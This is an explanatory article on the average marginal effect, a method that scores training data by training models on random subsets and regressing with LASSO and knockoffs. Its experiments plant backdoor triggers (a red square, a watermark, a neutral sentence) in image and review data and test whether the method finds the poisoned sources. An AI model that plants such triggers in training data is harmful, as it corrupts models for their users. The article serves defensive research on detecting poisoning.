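# Average Marginal Effect (AME): Measuring the Effect of Training Data with Randomized Experiments

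## What the AME measures and how it is computed

The average marginal effect (AME) is a score for how much one piece of training data changes the behaviour of a machine-learning model. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The AME belongs to training-data attribution, which identifies the training examples responsible for a given behaviour of a trained model. An image classifier, for example, learns by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit its examples, but the finished model has no record of which example changed which number. People want to know which examples were responsible so they can explain a wrong prediction, find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples, or decide what a contributor's data is worth.

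*Concept Influence* (2026) divides attribution methods into those that retrain the model on subsets of its data and those that estimate the result of retraining from gradients, the derivatives used to update the model during training. The AME belongs to the first group and treats the training set as the subject of a randomized experiment.

### The leave-one-out effect and why it vanishes

Lin and colleagues measure the behaviour under study with a utility, U(S), which is a value between 0 and 1 for a model trained on the subset S. For a single prediction, the utility can be the model's confidence that a certain photo shows a car. For overall performance, it can be the share of a test set that the model gets right. The AME assigns a score to each of N data sources. A source is either one example or a group of examples, such as all the reviews by one user. Measurements of U(S) are noisy because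 training involves chance, so two models trained on the same subset can differ in utility.

The simplest score is the leave-one-out effect, the utility of the full training set minus its utility without source n:

U(all) − U(all without n)

In their conference slides, Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect of a single training image with a model that labels a picture "car" with confidence 0.995. Retrained without that image, the model gives 0.98, so the image has an effect of 0.015. Removing any single image usually has an effect close to zero.

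An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, illustrates the problem. Lin and colleagues planted 50 images carrying a small red square among 50,000 training images, so that the model would misclassify any test image with the same square. They trained models on random subsets of many sizes and recorded each model's confidence in the wrong label for one such test image. Discarding up to half the training set at random left that confidence unchanged. The planted images made a difference only in subsets of roughly 10% to 50% of the data, where the confidence rose from zero to one.

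This happens because the planted images are redundant. A random half of the data still contains about 25 of the 50 planted images, which is evidently enough to teach the model the wrong association. Removing one image therefore changes almost nothing, even though the 50 together cause the whole behaviour.

The leave-one-out effect is unreliable even when it is measured better. In a version of the attack with 20 planted images, Lin and colleagues retrained the model 39 times, each time without one chosen image, and many of the planted images had effects nearly as low as those of clean ones. This is also evidence against influence functions, the best-known gradient method, because they approximate the same quantity.

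The noise is then much larger than the signal. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, computed leave-one-out effects on CIFAR-10 in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, so one run's ranking of the images did not predict another's. Averaging over many runs helps but takes much more compute. To check its attribution scores for 50 training examples of GPT2-small, a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs: 50 seeds, each with one full model and 50 models that lacked one example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, report growing doubt that the leave-one-out effect is a good target, even when it is computed exactly, because it is so sensitive to chance in retraining and tends to miss what examples do as a group.

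### Averaging over subsets of different sizes

If a source matters only in smaller subsets, the obvious remedy is to measure it there. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how small the subsets should be. Lin and colleagues therefore average over a range of sizes. They draw an inclusion probability p from a chosen distribution, build a random subset S by letting in each source other than n independently with probability p, and ask how much adding n would change the utility. The AME is the expected value of that change:

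AME(n) = E[ U(S + n) − U(S) ]

A source with a positive AME tends to increase the behaviour, and one with a negative AME tends to decrease it. The definition requires a new draw of p for each subset, which spreads the subsets over different sizes. If p were fixed, subsets of a large dataset would all be nearly the same size. With 50,000 sources and p fixed at 0.5, for example, nearly every subset would have within a few hundred of 25,000 members (the standard deviation is about 112). For models trained from scratch, Lin and colleagues draw p uniformly from the grid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8.

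A single well-chosen p is not enough, even within one dataset. For one test picture in the 20-image attack, the method found half of the planted images with subsets drawn at p = 0.4 and none with subsets drawn at p = 0.6. For another picture, it found 15% of the planted images at p = 0.4 and 25% at p = 0.6.

The name and the idea come from causal inference. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, study experiments that randomize several treatments at once. One of their examples is a survey in Uganda in which respondents chose between hypothetical presidential candidates whose ethnicity, record, platform and education varied at random. The average marginal effect of one attribute, say a good record, is its effect on the vote averaged over the distribution of the other attributes. Lin and colleagues apply this to training data by treating the inclusion of each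 source as a treatment and the utility as the outcome.

The AME averages over draws of p, so a source's AME is defined only for a given way of drawing p. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) make the same point about average effects in survey experiments in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, where they note that researchers often adopt a uniform distribution of attributes without much thought.

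The AME also builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data in *Data Shapley*, aiming to fairly pay people such as patients whose records train a medical model. The training sources are the players, and the model's performance is the payoff. For each subset size from 0 to N − 1, there is an average change in utility from adding source n to subsets of that size. The Shapley value of n is the equally weighted average of these N numbers. When p is uniform between 0 and 1, every subset size is equally likely, so the AME equals the Shapley value.

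Ghorbani and Zou also observed that a source tends to contribute less when it is added to a larger training set. They used this to save computation, setting the remaining contributions to zero once they became small. The AME uses the same observation to focus measurement on smaller training sets, where contributions are still large.

The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives equal weight to every subset instead of every subset size. It equals the AME with p fixed at 0.5, because independent fair coin flips make all subsets equally likely. Wang and Jia proposed the Banzhaf value as a measure of data value because it is robust to training noise. Averaging over subset sizes, as the Shapley value does, is not enough to provide this robustness. In their CIFAR-10 test, the Shapley value's rankings had a correlation of about 0.038 between runs, hardly higher than that of the leave-one-out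 rankings.

### An example with three key sources

A toy case that Lin and colleagues simulate shows how far these scores can differ. It has 1,000 sources, three of which are key. The utility is 1 if the subset contains at least two of those three and 0 otherwise.

Adding one of the key sources to a subset changes the utility only when exactly one of the other two is already there, because it takes two to bring the utility to 1. When each source is included with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is therefore the source's marginal effect at p. The effect is 0.32 at p = 0.2, rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5, and falls back to 0.32 at p = 0.8 and to 0 at p = 1. The scores differ in how they average this effect over p.

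| Score | How p is set | Value for a key source |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| AME on the grid | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.4 |

The leave-one-out effect is zero for all three sources, although removing any two of them would take the utility from 1 to 0. The other scores are all positive for these three sources and zero for the remaining 997, but they differ in size. Only the Shapley values add up to the utility of the full training set (three times 1/3 is 1), while the AMEs here sum to 1.2 and the Banzhaf values to 1.5. The sum matters if the scores are used to divide up a payment. Finding the sources behind a bad prediction mostly requires that the right ones score higher than the rest, so an AME of 0.4 works as well as a Shapley value of 1/3.

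### From random subsets to scores

Following the definition literally would be hopeless. It calls for a pair of models, with and without the source, for every source and every sampled subset. With 50,000 sources that means 100,000 trainings to get one noisy measurement of each. Lin and colleagues instead let every model count towards the scores of all the sources at once. The procedure runs as follows:

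1. Draw p at random from the grid.
2. Go through the N sources and put each one in the subset with probability p.
3. Train a model on that subset, either from scratch or, to save time, by briefly fine-tuning the full model on it.
4. Measure the utility of this subset model.
5. Write down a row of N numbers that records which sources were present and which were absent.
6. Repeat all this M times, then run a regression that predicts the M utilities from the M rows.

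The regression gives each source one coefficient, which, after rescaling, is the estimate of that source's AME. Datamodels, another attribution method, are similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as a linear regression from the presence of each training example to the model's output.

In the fifth step, simply comparing the models that had a source with the models that lacked it can make a useless source look valuable. When p is high, a model is more likely to include both that source and the key sources. In the three-source example, take one of the 997 sources that do nothing. On the grid, models that include it have an average utility of 0.63, and models that lack it have 0.37, so the source appears to be worth 0.27.

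To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues make the recorded numbers depend on p:

- source present: 1/(√v·p)
- source absent: −1/(√v·(1 − p))

Here v is the mean of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the distribution of p, about 5.21 on the grid. At p = 0.2, a present source gets about 2.19 and an absent one about −0.55. At p = 0.8, they get 0.55 and −2.19. The less likely outcome always gets the number of larger magnitude, and the expected value of a source's number is zero at every p. A source with no effect therefore no longer gets credit because p is high. The coding also gives each value of p the same weight in the result, as the definition of the AME requires, and the factor √v sets the variance of the numbers to 1. If p never varied, +1 for presence and −1 for absence would be enough.

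Lin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting coefficient equals the AME divided by √v. In the example, √v is about 2.28, so a key source with an AME of 0.4 would have a coefficient of about 0.175. The pseudocode in their paper, Algorithm 1, leaves out √v, so the numbers at p = 0.2 become 5 and −1.25. This only rescales the coefficients, and multiplying them by v instead of √v recovers the AME.

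Ordinary regression cannot finish the job, because there are usually far fewer subset models than sources. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, Lin and colleagues had 739 subset models and 5,025 sources. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit such data equally well. They therefore use LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. It picks the coefficients β that minimize

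Σ (measured utility − predicted utility)² + λ Σ |β|

where the first sum runs over the subset models and the second over the sources. A source has to improve the predictions by enough to pay for its coefficient, and most sources do not, so LASSO sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The method thus bets on sparsity, the assumption that only a few sources, k out of N, affect the behaviour in question. That is a natural bet for a prediction that a handful of planted images has corrupted. It is a riskier one for a prediction that thousands of ordinary images support a little each.

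The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Lin and colleagues choose it by 20-fold cross-validation. They divide the subset models into 20 parts, fit the regression on 19, test how well it predicts the utilities in the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Many values of λ do about equally well. Among those whose error is within one standard deviation of the lowest, they choose the largest, which keeps the fewest sources. This helps them avoid flagging sources that had no effect, but it also misses some that did. When they want to estimate Shapley values and don't need a short list of sources, they use the λ with the lowest error.

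The first three steps do not depend on the behaviour under study, so one can train the subset models once, store them, and reuse them for new queries. For each query, one runs every stored model on the new input, records the new utilities, and fits the regression again with the same rows. Lin and colleagues used the 739 ImageNet models for a batch of 40 such queries. They also reused the models they had trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 planted images to look for the training images behind the predictions on 39 ordinary test pictures unrelated to the attack.

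## What is proved about the estimate

The regression models the utility as a sum of fixed contributions from each source, but in training these contributions are not fixed. The planted images, for instance, are redundant, so the effect of one depends on how many others are present. Lin and colleagues prove that the coefficients still measure the AME, and they bound the error when the number of models is limited.

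### Why the coefficients equal the AME

Write Xₙ for the coded number of source n, which is 1/(√v·p) when the source is present and −1/(√v·(1 − p)) when it is absent. Write Y for the utility of the subset model. The proof uses three properties of the coding:

- **Mean zero at every p.** The source is present with probability p, so the expected value of Xₙ is p/(√v·p) − (1 − p)/(√v·(1 − p)) = 1/√v − 1/√v = 0.
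- **No correlation between sources.** At a given p, sources enter the subset independently, so the expected product of two coded numbers is the product of their means, which is zero. Averaging over p leaves it at zero.
- **Unit variance.** At a given p, the expected square of Xₙ is 1/(v·p) + 1/(v·(1 − p)), which equals 1/(v·p(1 − p)). Since v is the mean of 1/(p(1 − p)), the average over p is 1.

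The best linear fit is the set of coefficients β that minimizes the expected squared error, E[(Y − Σ βₙXₙ)²]. Multiplying out the square and using the last two properties gives

E[Y²] − 2 Σ βₙ E[XₙY] + Σ βₙ²

Each coefficient now stands in terms of its own, so one can minimize over each separately. The minimum is at βₙ = E[XₙY]. To find this value, take a fixed p again. The probability p of being present cancels the p in the coding, and 1 − p cancels in the same way, which leaves

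E[XₙY | p] = (1/√v) · (E[Y | p, n present] − E[Y | p, n absent])

The other sources are included independently of n, so both averages are taken over the same mix of other sources. The difference between the averages is therefore the expected effect of adding n at that p. Averaging over p gives AME(n)/√v, which is Proposition 3.2 of the paper.

This argument does not require effects to be additive. In the example with three key sources, the best linear fit explains only 37% of the variance in utility on the grid, yet its coefficients equal the AMEs exactly. Interactions between sources go into the residual, where they do not bias the coefficients but do act as noise when the regression is fitted to a limited number of models.

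### How many models LASSO needs

For a limited number of models M, Lin and colleagues rely on a theorem about LASSO by Lecué and Mendelson (2016), in *Regularization and the small-ball method I*. It applies to uncorrelated variables with unit variance that rarely take extreme values. The coded numbers qualify as long as p stays away from 0 and 1. The result is Proposition 3.3. If k sources have a non-zero AME and M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), then there is a penalty λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

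‖β̂ − AME/√v‖ ≤ C · √(k·log N / M)

Here β̂ is the list of LASSO coefficients, and the bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constant C depends only on δ and the range of the coded numbers.

Multiplying by √v turns this into a bound on the error in the AMEs themselves. To bring that error down to ε, one needs

M = C² · v · k · log N / ε²

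For a fixed ε, the required number of models grows as k log N, where N is the number of sources. Lin and colleagues give this rate in their abstract. If k stays the same, going from 50,000 sources to 50 million raises the required number of models by 64%.

But a fixed ε can be too large to be useful. Suppose k sources share a total effect of 1 equally. Each has an AME of 1/k, so the vector of AMEs has length √(k · 1/k²) = 1/√k, which is 0.14 for k = 50. Guessing zero for every source, without training any models, would be off by only 0.14, so a guarantee of ε = 0.2 is uninformative here. An informative ε must be smaller than 1/√k, which makes the bound on M grow as k² log N. Lin and colleagues do not state this, but it follows from their bound. With 50 contributors among 50,000 sources, k log N is about 540 and k² log N about 27,000, before constants. Since the bound is an upper limit, fewer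 models may be enough in practice.

Proposition 3.3 establishes only that a good λ exists. Lecué and Mendelson set λ in proportion to the size of the noise (everything the best linear fit fails to explain), which nobody knows beforehand. Their sequel, *Regularization and the small-ball method II* (2016), has a bound for every λ above a threshold, but the threshold also depends on the noise. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and choose λ by cross-validation, so the proposition does not cover the estimates they computed.

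The proposition also assumes that all but k sources have an AME of exactly zero. Lecué and Mendelson's theorem still holds if the remaining AMEs are small but not zero, and Lin and colleagues extend their results to this case, which they call approximate sparsity. If σ is the sum of the absolute AMEs outside the k largest, the guaranteed error cannot fall below roughly σ/√k, ignoring constants, however many models one trains.

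This floor can be high. Suppose 50 planted images have an AME of 1/50 each and the other 49,950 images have an AME of 0.00001 each. The small AMEs sum to about 0.5, which puts the floor at about 0.07, half the length of the planted images' AME vector. If the small AMEs were ten times larger, the guarantee would be too weak to be useful, even though an effect of 0.0001 is far too small to notice in any single image.

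### When the AME is the Shapley value

Lin and colleagues prove in Proposition 2.1 that the AME equals the Shapley value when p is uniform between 0 and 1. Their proof uses the formula for the distribution of subset sizes. In another argument, which needs no integrals, each of the N sources gets a random number between 0 and 1. Source n's number serves as p, and the subset consists of all sources with smaller numbers. Every other source then enters independently with probability p, as the definition of the AME requires.

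Source n's number is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest, so the subset is equally likely to have any size from 0 to N − 1. By symmetry, all subsets of the same size are equally likely, so each subset's probability equals its weight in the Shapley value. The random numbers also put the sources in a random order, in which source n joins those ahead of it. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives the average change over such orders as an equivalent definition of the Shapley value.

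The AME reduces to the Shapley value when p, or equivalently the subset's size, is uniform. The AME paper's abstract states the condition as "subsets are sampled from the uniform distribution", which is easy to misread because, taken literally, it would make every subset equally likely and give the Banzhaf value. With four sources, for example, the three sources other than n form eight subsets: one empty, three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. Equal weight on every subset puts 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 on the four sizes, whereas the Shapley value puts 1/4 on each. In general, the weight on a single subset of size s is 1/2^(N−1) for the Banzhaf value, and 1/N divided by the number of subsets of that size for the Shapley value (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*).

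The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two utilities are the sums of the scores.
- **Null player:** a source that never changes the utility scores zero.
- **Symmetry:** relabelling the sources does not affect their scores.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the utility of the full training set (taking the utility of the empty set as zero).

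The AME satisfies linearity, null player and symmetry, but generally not efficiency. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, use a theorem that a score has these three properties exactly when it is a semivalue, meaning a weighted average of a source's marginal effects with weights that depend only on subset size. The AME is a semivalue because any distribution of p produces such weights. Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total for every utility are identical. An AME that differs from the Shapley value must therefore violate efficiency for some utility.

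Linearity is useful in practice. If the utility is the average confidence over a test set, a source's AME is the average of its AMEs for the individual predictions. Losing the efficiency property matters mainly when someone uses the scores to divide a payment.

Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley is the AME with p drawn from a beta distribution, a family of distributions on 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. They prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of a source's average marginal effect grows with the square of the subset size, while the effect itself usually shrinks, so large subsets contribute mostly noise. This is why they designed Beta Shapley to put more weight on small subsets. The two papers order the parameters differently. Kwon and Zou's Beta(α, β)-Shapley corresponds to p drawn from Beta(β, α), while Lin and colleagues write Beta(α, β) for both.

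### Estimating Shapley values with fewer models

Since the AME with uniform p is the Shapley value, it is tempting to draw p uniformly from 0 to 1 and run the regression. The proof then breaks down. A present source gets a number proportional to 1/p, which has no upper limit as p approaches 0, and v becomes infinite. Lin and colleagues therefore draw p uniformly from ε′ to 1 − ε′, where ε′ is a small cut-off. For a monotone utility, one that never falls when data is added, they prove that

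‖AME − Shapley value‖ ≤ 4ε′ + 2√(2ε′)

The proof starts with the cut-off ε′, which can raise the probability of drawing any particular subset by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2ε′). For cut-offs up to 1/4, this is a relative increase of at most Δ = 4ε′. With a monotone utility, no marginal effect is negative, so a source's AME can exceed its Shapley value by at most Δ times that value. The Shapley values sum to at most 1, so the vector of excesses has length at most Δ. Where the AME is lower, the shortfall is at most 2Δ and also at most the Shapley value. Its square is therefore at most 2Δ times the Shapley value, so the vector of shortfalls has length at most √(2Δ). The bound is the sum of the two lengths, Δ + √(2Δ).

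Even a cut-off of ε′ = 0.01 can be too large, because the bound is then 0.32, more than twice the length of the Shapley vector for 50 equal contributors. Lowering ε′ to 0.001 reduces the bound to 0.09, but it also widens the range of the coded numbers, which then reach about 270, and the constant C depends on that range. Lin and colleagues offer another coding that avoids such large numbers. A present source becomes √v·(1 − p) and an absent one −√v·p, and values of p near the ends of its range are drawn more often to compensate. The best linear fit still equals AME/√v, and at ε′ = 0.001 no coded number exceeds 3.8 in magnitude.

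Monotonicity is a demanding assumption because mislabelled examples can lower a model's accuracy, and finding such examples is one of the main uses of these scores. Without monotonicity, Lin and colleagues prove only that each source's AME is within 8ε′ of its Shapley value, so the vector of errors can still be long when there are many sources. Neither result covers the grid from 0.2 to 0.8.

For a monotone utility and sparse Shapley values, the regression needs on the order of k log N models. The table compares this with the earlier methods Jia and colleagues analysed. Each rate is for a fixed error, measured as the length of the error vector.

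| Method | Assumptions | Utility evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | bounded utility | N² log N |
| Group testing | bounded utility | N (log N)² |
| Compressive permutation sampling | monotone utility, sparse values | N log log N |
| AME regression | monotone utility, sparse values | k log N |

Compressive permutation sampling was the best previous method for the sparse case. It adds the sources one by one in a random order and measures the utility after each addition, so each order takes N evaluations. Sparsity reduces the number of orders needed to about log log N, but the factor N remains. The AME regression avoids this factor because it uses every evaluation to estimate all N scores. For 50 contributors among 50,000 sources, and leaving out constants, N log log N is about 119,000 and k log N is about 540. The earlier problem with ε does not change this ratio, because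 Jia and colleagues' bound for permutation sampling also contains 1/ε². Permutation sampling does better if a model can learn one example at a time without retraining, because each order then takes only one training run and about log log N runs are enough.

Group testing also uses each evaluation for every source. According to *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023), it needs about N/ε² evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. Newer methods that don't assume sparsity still need at least about N evaluations for their guarantees. Witter and colleagues prove an error bound that holds with a number of evaluations proportional to N. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives error formulas for several common estimators, and these formulas become accurate at about N times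 a power of log N evaluations. The AME's better rate therefore depends on sparsity.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

A small total error does not guarantee that every source with a positive coefficient had an effect. That matters to someone who is about to delete data or accuse a contributor of poisoning it. Lin and colleagues therefore add a filter from Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, which compares each source with a fake one, its knockoff. The procedure runs as follows:

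1. For every subset model and every source, draw a pretend inclusion with the same p and code it in the same way. Training ignores it.
2. Run LASSO on the N real variables and the N knockoffs together, along with variables that record the value of p.
3. For each source, compute W, its coefficient minus its knockoff's coefficient, counting negative coefficients as zero.
4. Choose a target q for the share of false discoveries. Find the smallest threshold t above zero at which the number of sources with W ≤ −t is at most q times the number with W ≥ t.
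5. Select the sources with W ≥ t.

At a given p, a source and its knockoff are independent draws from the same distribution. If the source has no effect on the utility, the regression cannot detect a swap of the two. Its W is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, and Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for all such sources are independent. The number of sources with W ≤ −t thus estimates how many sources with no effect have W ≥ t. If 20 sources have W ≥ t and two have W ≤ −t, probably about two of the 20 have no effect.

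The guarantee is slightly weaker than a limit on the expected share of false discoveries:

E[ false selections / (all selections + 1/q) ] ≤ q

False selections are selected sources that do not contribute to the behaviour. The formula printed in the AME paper counts the selected sources that do contribute, which must be a misprint. The 1/q added to the denominator matters when few sources are selected. With q = 0.1, a procedure that always selected just one source, which never contributed, would score 1/11, below the limit of 0.1. Lin and colleagues accept this because the version with an exact guarantee works less well when there are few contributors to find.

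Most of the paper's experiments use q = 0, so the procedure selects only sources whose W is larger than the size of every negative W. The formula gives no useful bound at q = 0, but the coin-flip argument still does. When the useless sources are ranked from largest to smallest by the size of their W, the procedure can select only those that come before the first negative one. The expected number of heads before the first tail is one, so on average the procedure selects at most one useless source. One useless source is a small part of a list of 40 but half of a list of two.

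This guarantee requires fewer assumptions than the LASSO bound. It holds for any number of models and any relation between data and utility, does not need sparsity, and allows λ to be chosen by cross-validation. However, the procedure may still find nothing.

It also requires that a source with an AME of zero carry no further information about the utility once p and the presence of all other sources are known. This condition can fail. Candès and colleagues give the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two variables is "on". If the two variables are training sources, adding one raises the utility when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. The average effect at a given p is 1 − 2p, which averages to zero over the grid, so both sources have an AME of zero even though together they determine the outcome.

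The coin-flip argument also covers only sources with no effect. It does not limit how often the procedure selects a source that works against the behaviour, although such a source would first need a positive coefficient by mistake. Most training images probably shift the model's confidence by a tiny amount, so the argument does not strictly apply to them either.

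## What the experiments found and what they cost

Attribution methods are hard to check because we usually don't know which training examples caused a prediction. To create a known cause, Lin and colleagues poison a few sources so that the model learns one specific mistake. They choose a test input that triggers the mistake and use the model's confidence in the wrong label as the utility. Then they check whether the method selects the poisoned sources.

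### Finding planted data

They ran six such tests. Two use the red square on CIFAR-10, one with 50 planted images and one with 20. On ImageNet, the trigger is a watermark, and a source is a set of images from the same web location. On a million Amazon book reviews, the trigger is a neutral sentence, and a source holds the reviews of one or more users. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each writer is a source, and each of the ten poisoned sources is a copy of one real writer's digits, all labelled 6. The sixth test, Poison Frogs, changes ten CIFAR-10 images too slightly for people to notice and retrains only the last layer of the model.

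In the table, precision is the share of selected sources that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that are selected. All results use knockoffs. The number of subset models is M = c·k·log₂N, where c is a constant that varies by test.

| Test | Poisoned sources | Training | c | Models (about) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 10 of 4,960 | last layer only | 8 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
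| CIFAR-10, 50 images | 50 of 50,000 | from scratch | 16 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images | 50 of 50,000 | warm-started | 24 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images | 20 of 49,970 | from scratch | 8 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images | 20 of 49,970 | warm-started | 48 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST | 10 of 3,578 | from scratch | 16 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
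| ImageNet | 5 of 5,025 | warm-started | 12 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 | warm-started | 24 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is above 95% in every test, so a source the method selects is very likely to be a real cause. These averages exclude queries for which the method selected nothing, where precision is undefined. Recall varies much more. With 50 planted images and training from scratch, the method finds about 27 of them.

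The 27 images are enough to reveal the attack because they all contain the same red square, which a user can then search for directly. But deleting only those 27 might not fix the model, because the attack also works with a random half of the planted images.

### LASSO against a simpler estimate

One could estimate the AME without regression by subtracting the average utility without a source from the average utility with it. Lin and colleagues compared this simpler method with LASSO without knockoffs, setting the simpler method's threshold so that both had the same recall.

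On the reviews, LASSO had a precision of 97.9%, compared with 5.6% for the difference in means. At 5.6% precision, finding nearly all of the 11 poisoned sources means also flagging roughly 180 clean ones. The gap was also wide on CIFAR-10 with 20 images and warm-starting (98.2% against 9.2%), and on CIFAR-10 with 50 images trained from scratch (88.3% against 28.5%). The difference in means probably does worse because the effects of all the other sources add noise to it, whereas the regression accounts for the strong ones.

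LASSO didn't always improve on the difference in means. The two methods were close on ImageNet (100% against 94.2%) and on CIFAR-10 with 20 images and training from scratch (79.9% against 76.7%). On Poison Frogs, the difference in means had 100% precision and LASSO had 84%.

Knockoffs correct most of LASSO's shortfall in precision. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images and warm-starting, they raise precision from 76.4% to 97.5%, while recall falls only from 89.6% to 87.1%. They matter most when there are few subset models. LASSO alone then selects more clean sources, whereas with knockoffs precision stays high and fewer sources are selected. Lin and colleagues found that raising the target q above zero improved recall only slightly and lowered precision a lot.

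### Other ways to find the poison

Influence functions did badly. On CIFAR-10 with 20 planted images, only two were among the 190 images with the highest influence scores, which is better than chance but too poor to find the attack.

Representer Points, a stronger competing method, scores a training example by multiplying the similarity between its features and the test input's by a measure of the example's importance to the model. It doesn't require training models on subsets of the data, but its results depend heavily on a regularization setting. Lin and colleagues tuned this setting using the true answers, then compared the two methods' precision at the AME's recall. Representer Points did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with 50 images (99.9% against the AME's 96.9%) and equally well on EMNIST (both 100%). It did worse on ImageNet (85.9% against 100%) and on CIFAR-10 with 20 images (68.9%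 against 95.3%).

A real user could not tune it this way. The setting that gave 99.9% with 50 planted images gave 18% with 20. With the small value that its inventors recommend, precision on both CIFAR-10 tests was below 1%. Still, the method needs so little computation and can do so well that it would be a serious competitor if someone found a way to choose the setting without knowing the answers.

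The third comparison was with SCAn, a detector that looks for outliers among the features in the model's last hidden layer and needs some data known to be clean. On EMNIST and ImageNet it found every poisoned source and selected no clean ones, while the AME's recall was about 78%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 images, a version that Lin and colleagues adapted to rank examples performed about as well as the AME. With 20 images, its precision was only 11% at a recall of 60%. SCAn's test for which class contains the poison worked only on EMNIST.

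Another limitation of an outlier detector is that its output does not depend on the prediction being explained. Lin and colleagues planted three attacks in CIFAR-10 at once, each with 20 images and its own trigger position. SCAn put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones. The AME identified the right attack for each query, with precision of 96% to 97% and recall of 65.5% to 89.5%.

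### What the subset models cost

For CIFAR-10 with 50 planted images, the formula with c = 16 gives 16 × 50 × 15.6, or about 12,500 models. Training one from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training them all one after another would take about 376 hours, or nearly 16 days. Retraining once without each training image would take four times as long and would give the nearly useless leave-one-out effects. But training a small image classifier 12,500 times is still a lot of work, and training a large model that many times would be infeasible for most users.

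The formula also needs k, the number of sources that matter, which is what a user is trying to find out. Lin and colleagues knew k because they had planted the data. The constant c is also hard to choose, since it ranges from 8 to 48 in their tests. A user who trains too few models will probably still get a trustworthy list because of the knockoffs, but it may be short or empty. A user could avoid guessing k by adding models until the list stops growing.

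The experiment on reviews used more models than sources, about 2,600 for 1,000. Even ordinary regression has a unique solution in that case, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method works when there are few models relative to sources. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments are better evidence of that.

Each query also takes computing time, though much less. Loading and running the 739 stored models for a batch of 40 ImageNet queries took 22 minutes on one graphics card, not including the regression.

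### Warm-starting

Warm-starting reduces training time by briefly fine-tuning the full model on each subset. This usually takes about as many steps as one pass through the full data, and a CIFAR-10 subset model takes 7.9 seconds to train. With c = 24, the 50-image test requires about 18,700 models, which take only 41 hours to train, and recall rises from 54.4% to 87.1%.

A warm-started model has already learned from every source. Fine-tuning can only make it forget the sources outside the subset, and a few remaining planted images are enough for the attack to keep working. Lin and colleagues therefore use smaller subsets, with p drawn from 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They also choose the learning rate so that the accuracy of most subset models drops by roughly 20%. With a much lower rate, the model would stay poisoned whatever the subset contained. The resulting score is only a proxy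 for the AME of models trained from scratch, because even sources absent from the subset influenced the starting model.

The method can also fail with warm-starting. With 20 planted images and c = 8, recall was 58.8% for training from scratch and 0.8% for warm-starting. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise and to the number of planted images needed to trigger the attack. At p = 0.1, a subset contains on average five of 50 planted images but only two of 20. The small subsets that warm-starting favours are therefore informative about the 50-image attack but much less so about the 20-image one.

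Training more models solved the problem, and recall reached 64.8% at c = 48. This takes six times as many models as training from scratch at c = 8, but at the speeds above it needs about 33 hours instead of 75. Warm-starting is therefore still faster here, provided the user knows that c = 8 is too low for it.

### Searching in two levels

When data come in natural groups, one can look for the groups that contain poisoned data before looking for the individual sources. Lin and colleagues tried this on the reviews, treating each of the 307,159 users as a separate source. They sorted the users by the date of their first review into 308 groups of up to 1,000, then poisoned data from ten users in one group and five in another.

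To build a subset, they include each group with probability p₁ and then each user of an included group with probability p₂. A first regression on the 308 groups finds those that contributed. A second one covers the groups and the individual users of the selected groups, and codes each of these users as follows:

- group and user present: 1/(p₁p₂)
- group present, user absent: −1/(p₁(1 − p₂))
- group absent: 0

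The average over p₂ is zero whether or not the group is present, so a user gets no credit just for belonging to a group that matters. Both regressions use the same subset models.

With 1,588 models, the two-level search found 60% of the poisoned users at nearly 100% precision. The ordinary method, with the same number of models and all 307,159 users in one regression, found none. The two-level search was also faster, taking about 51 seconds per query instead of 741, because its second regression covers only a few thousand users. Much of this gain depends on the poison being concentrated. If the 15 poisoned users had been in 15 different groups, each group would have had a weaker effect, and the second regression would have covered about 15,000 users.

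### Ordinary predictions

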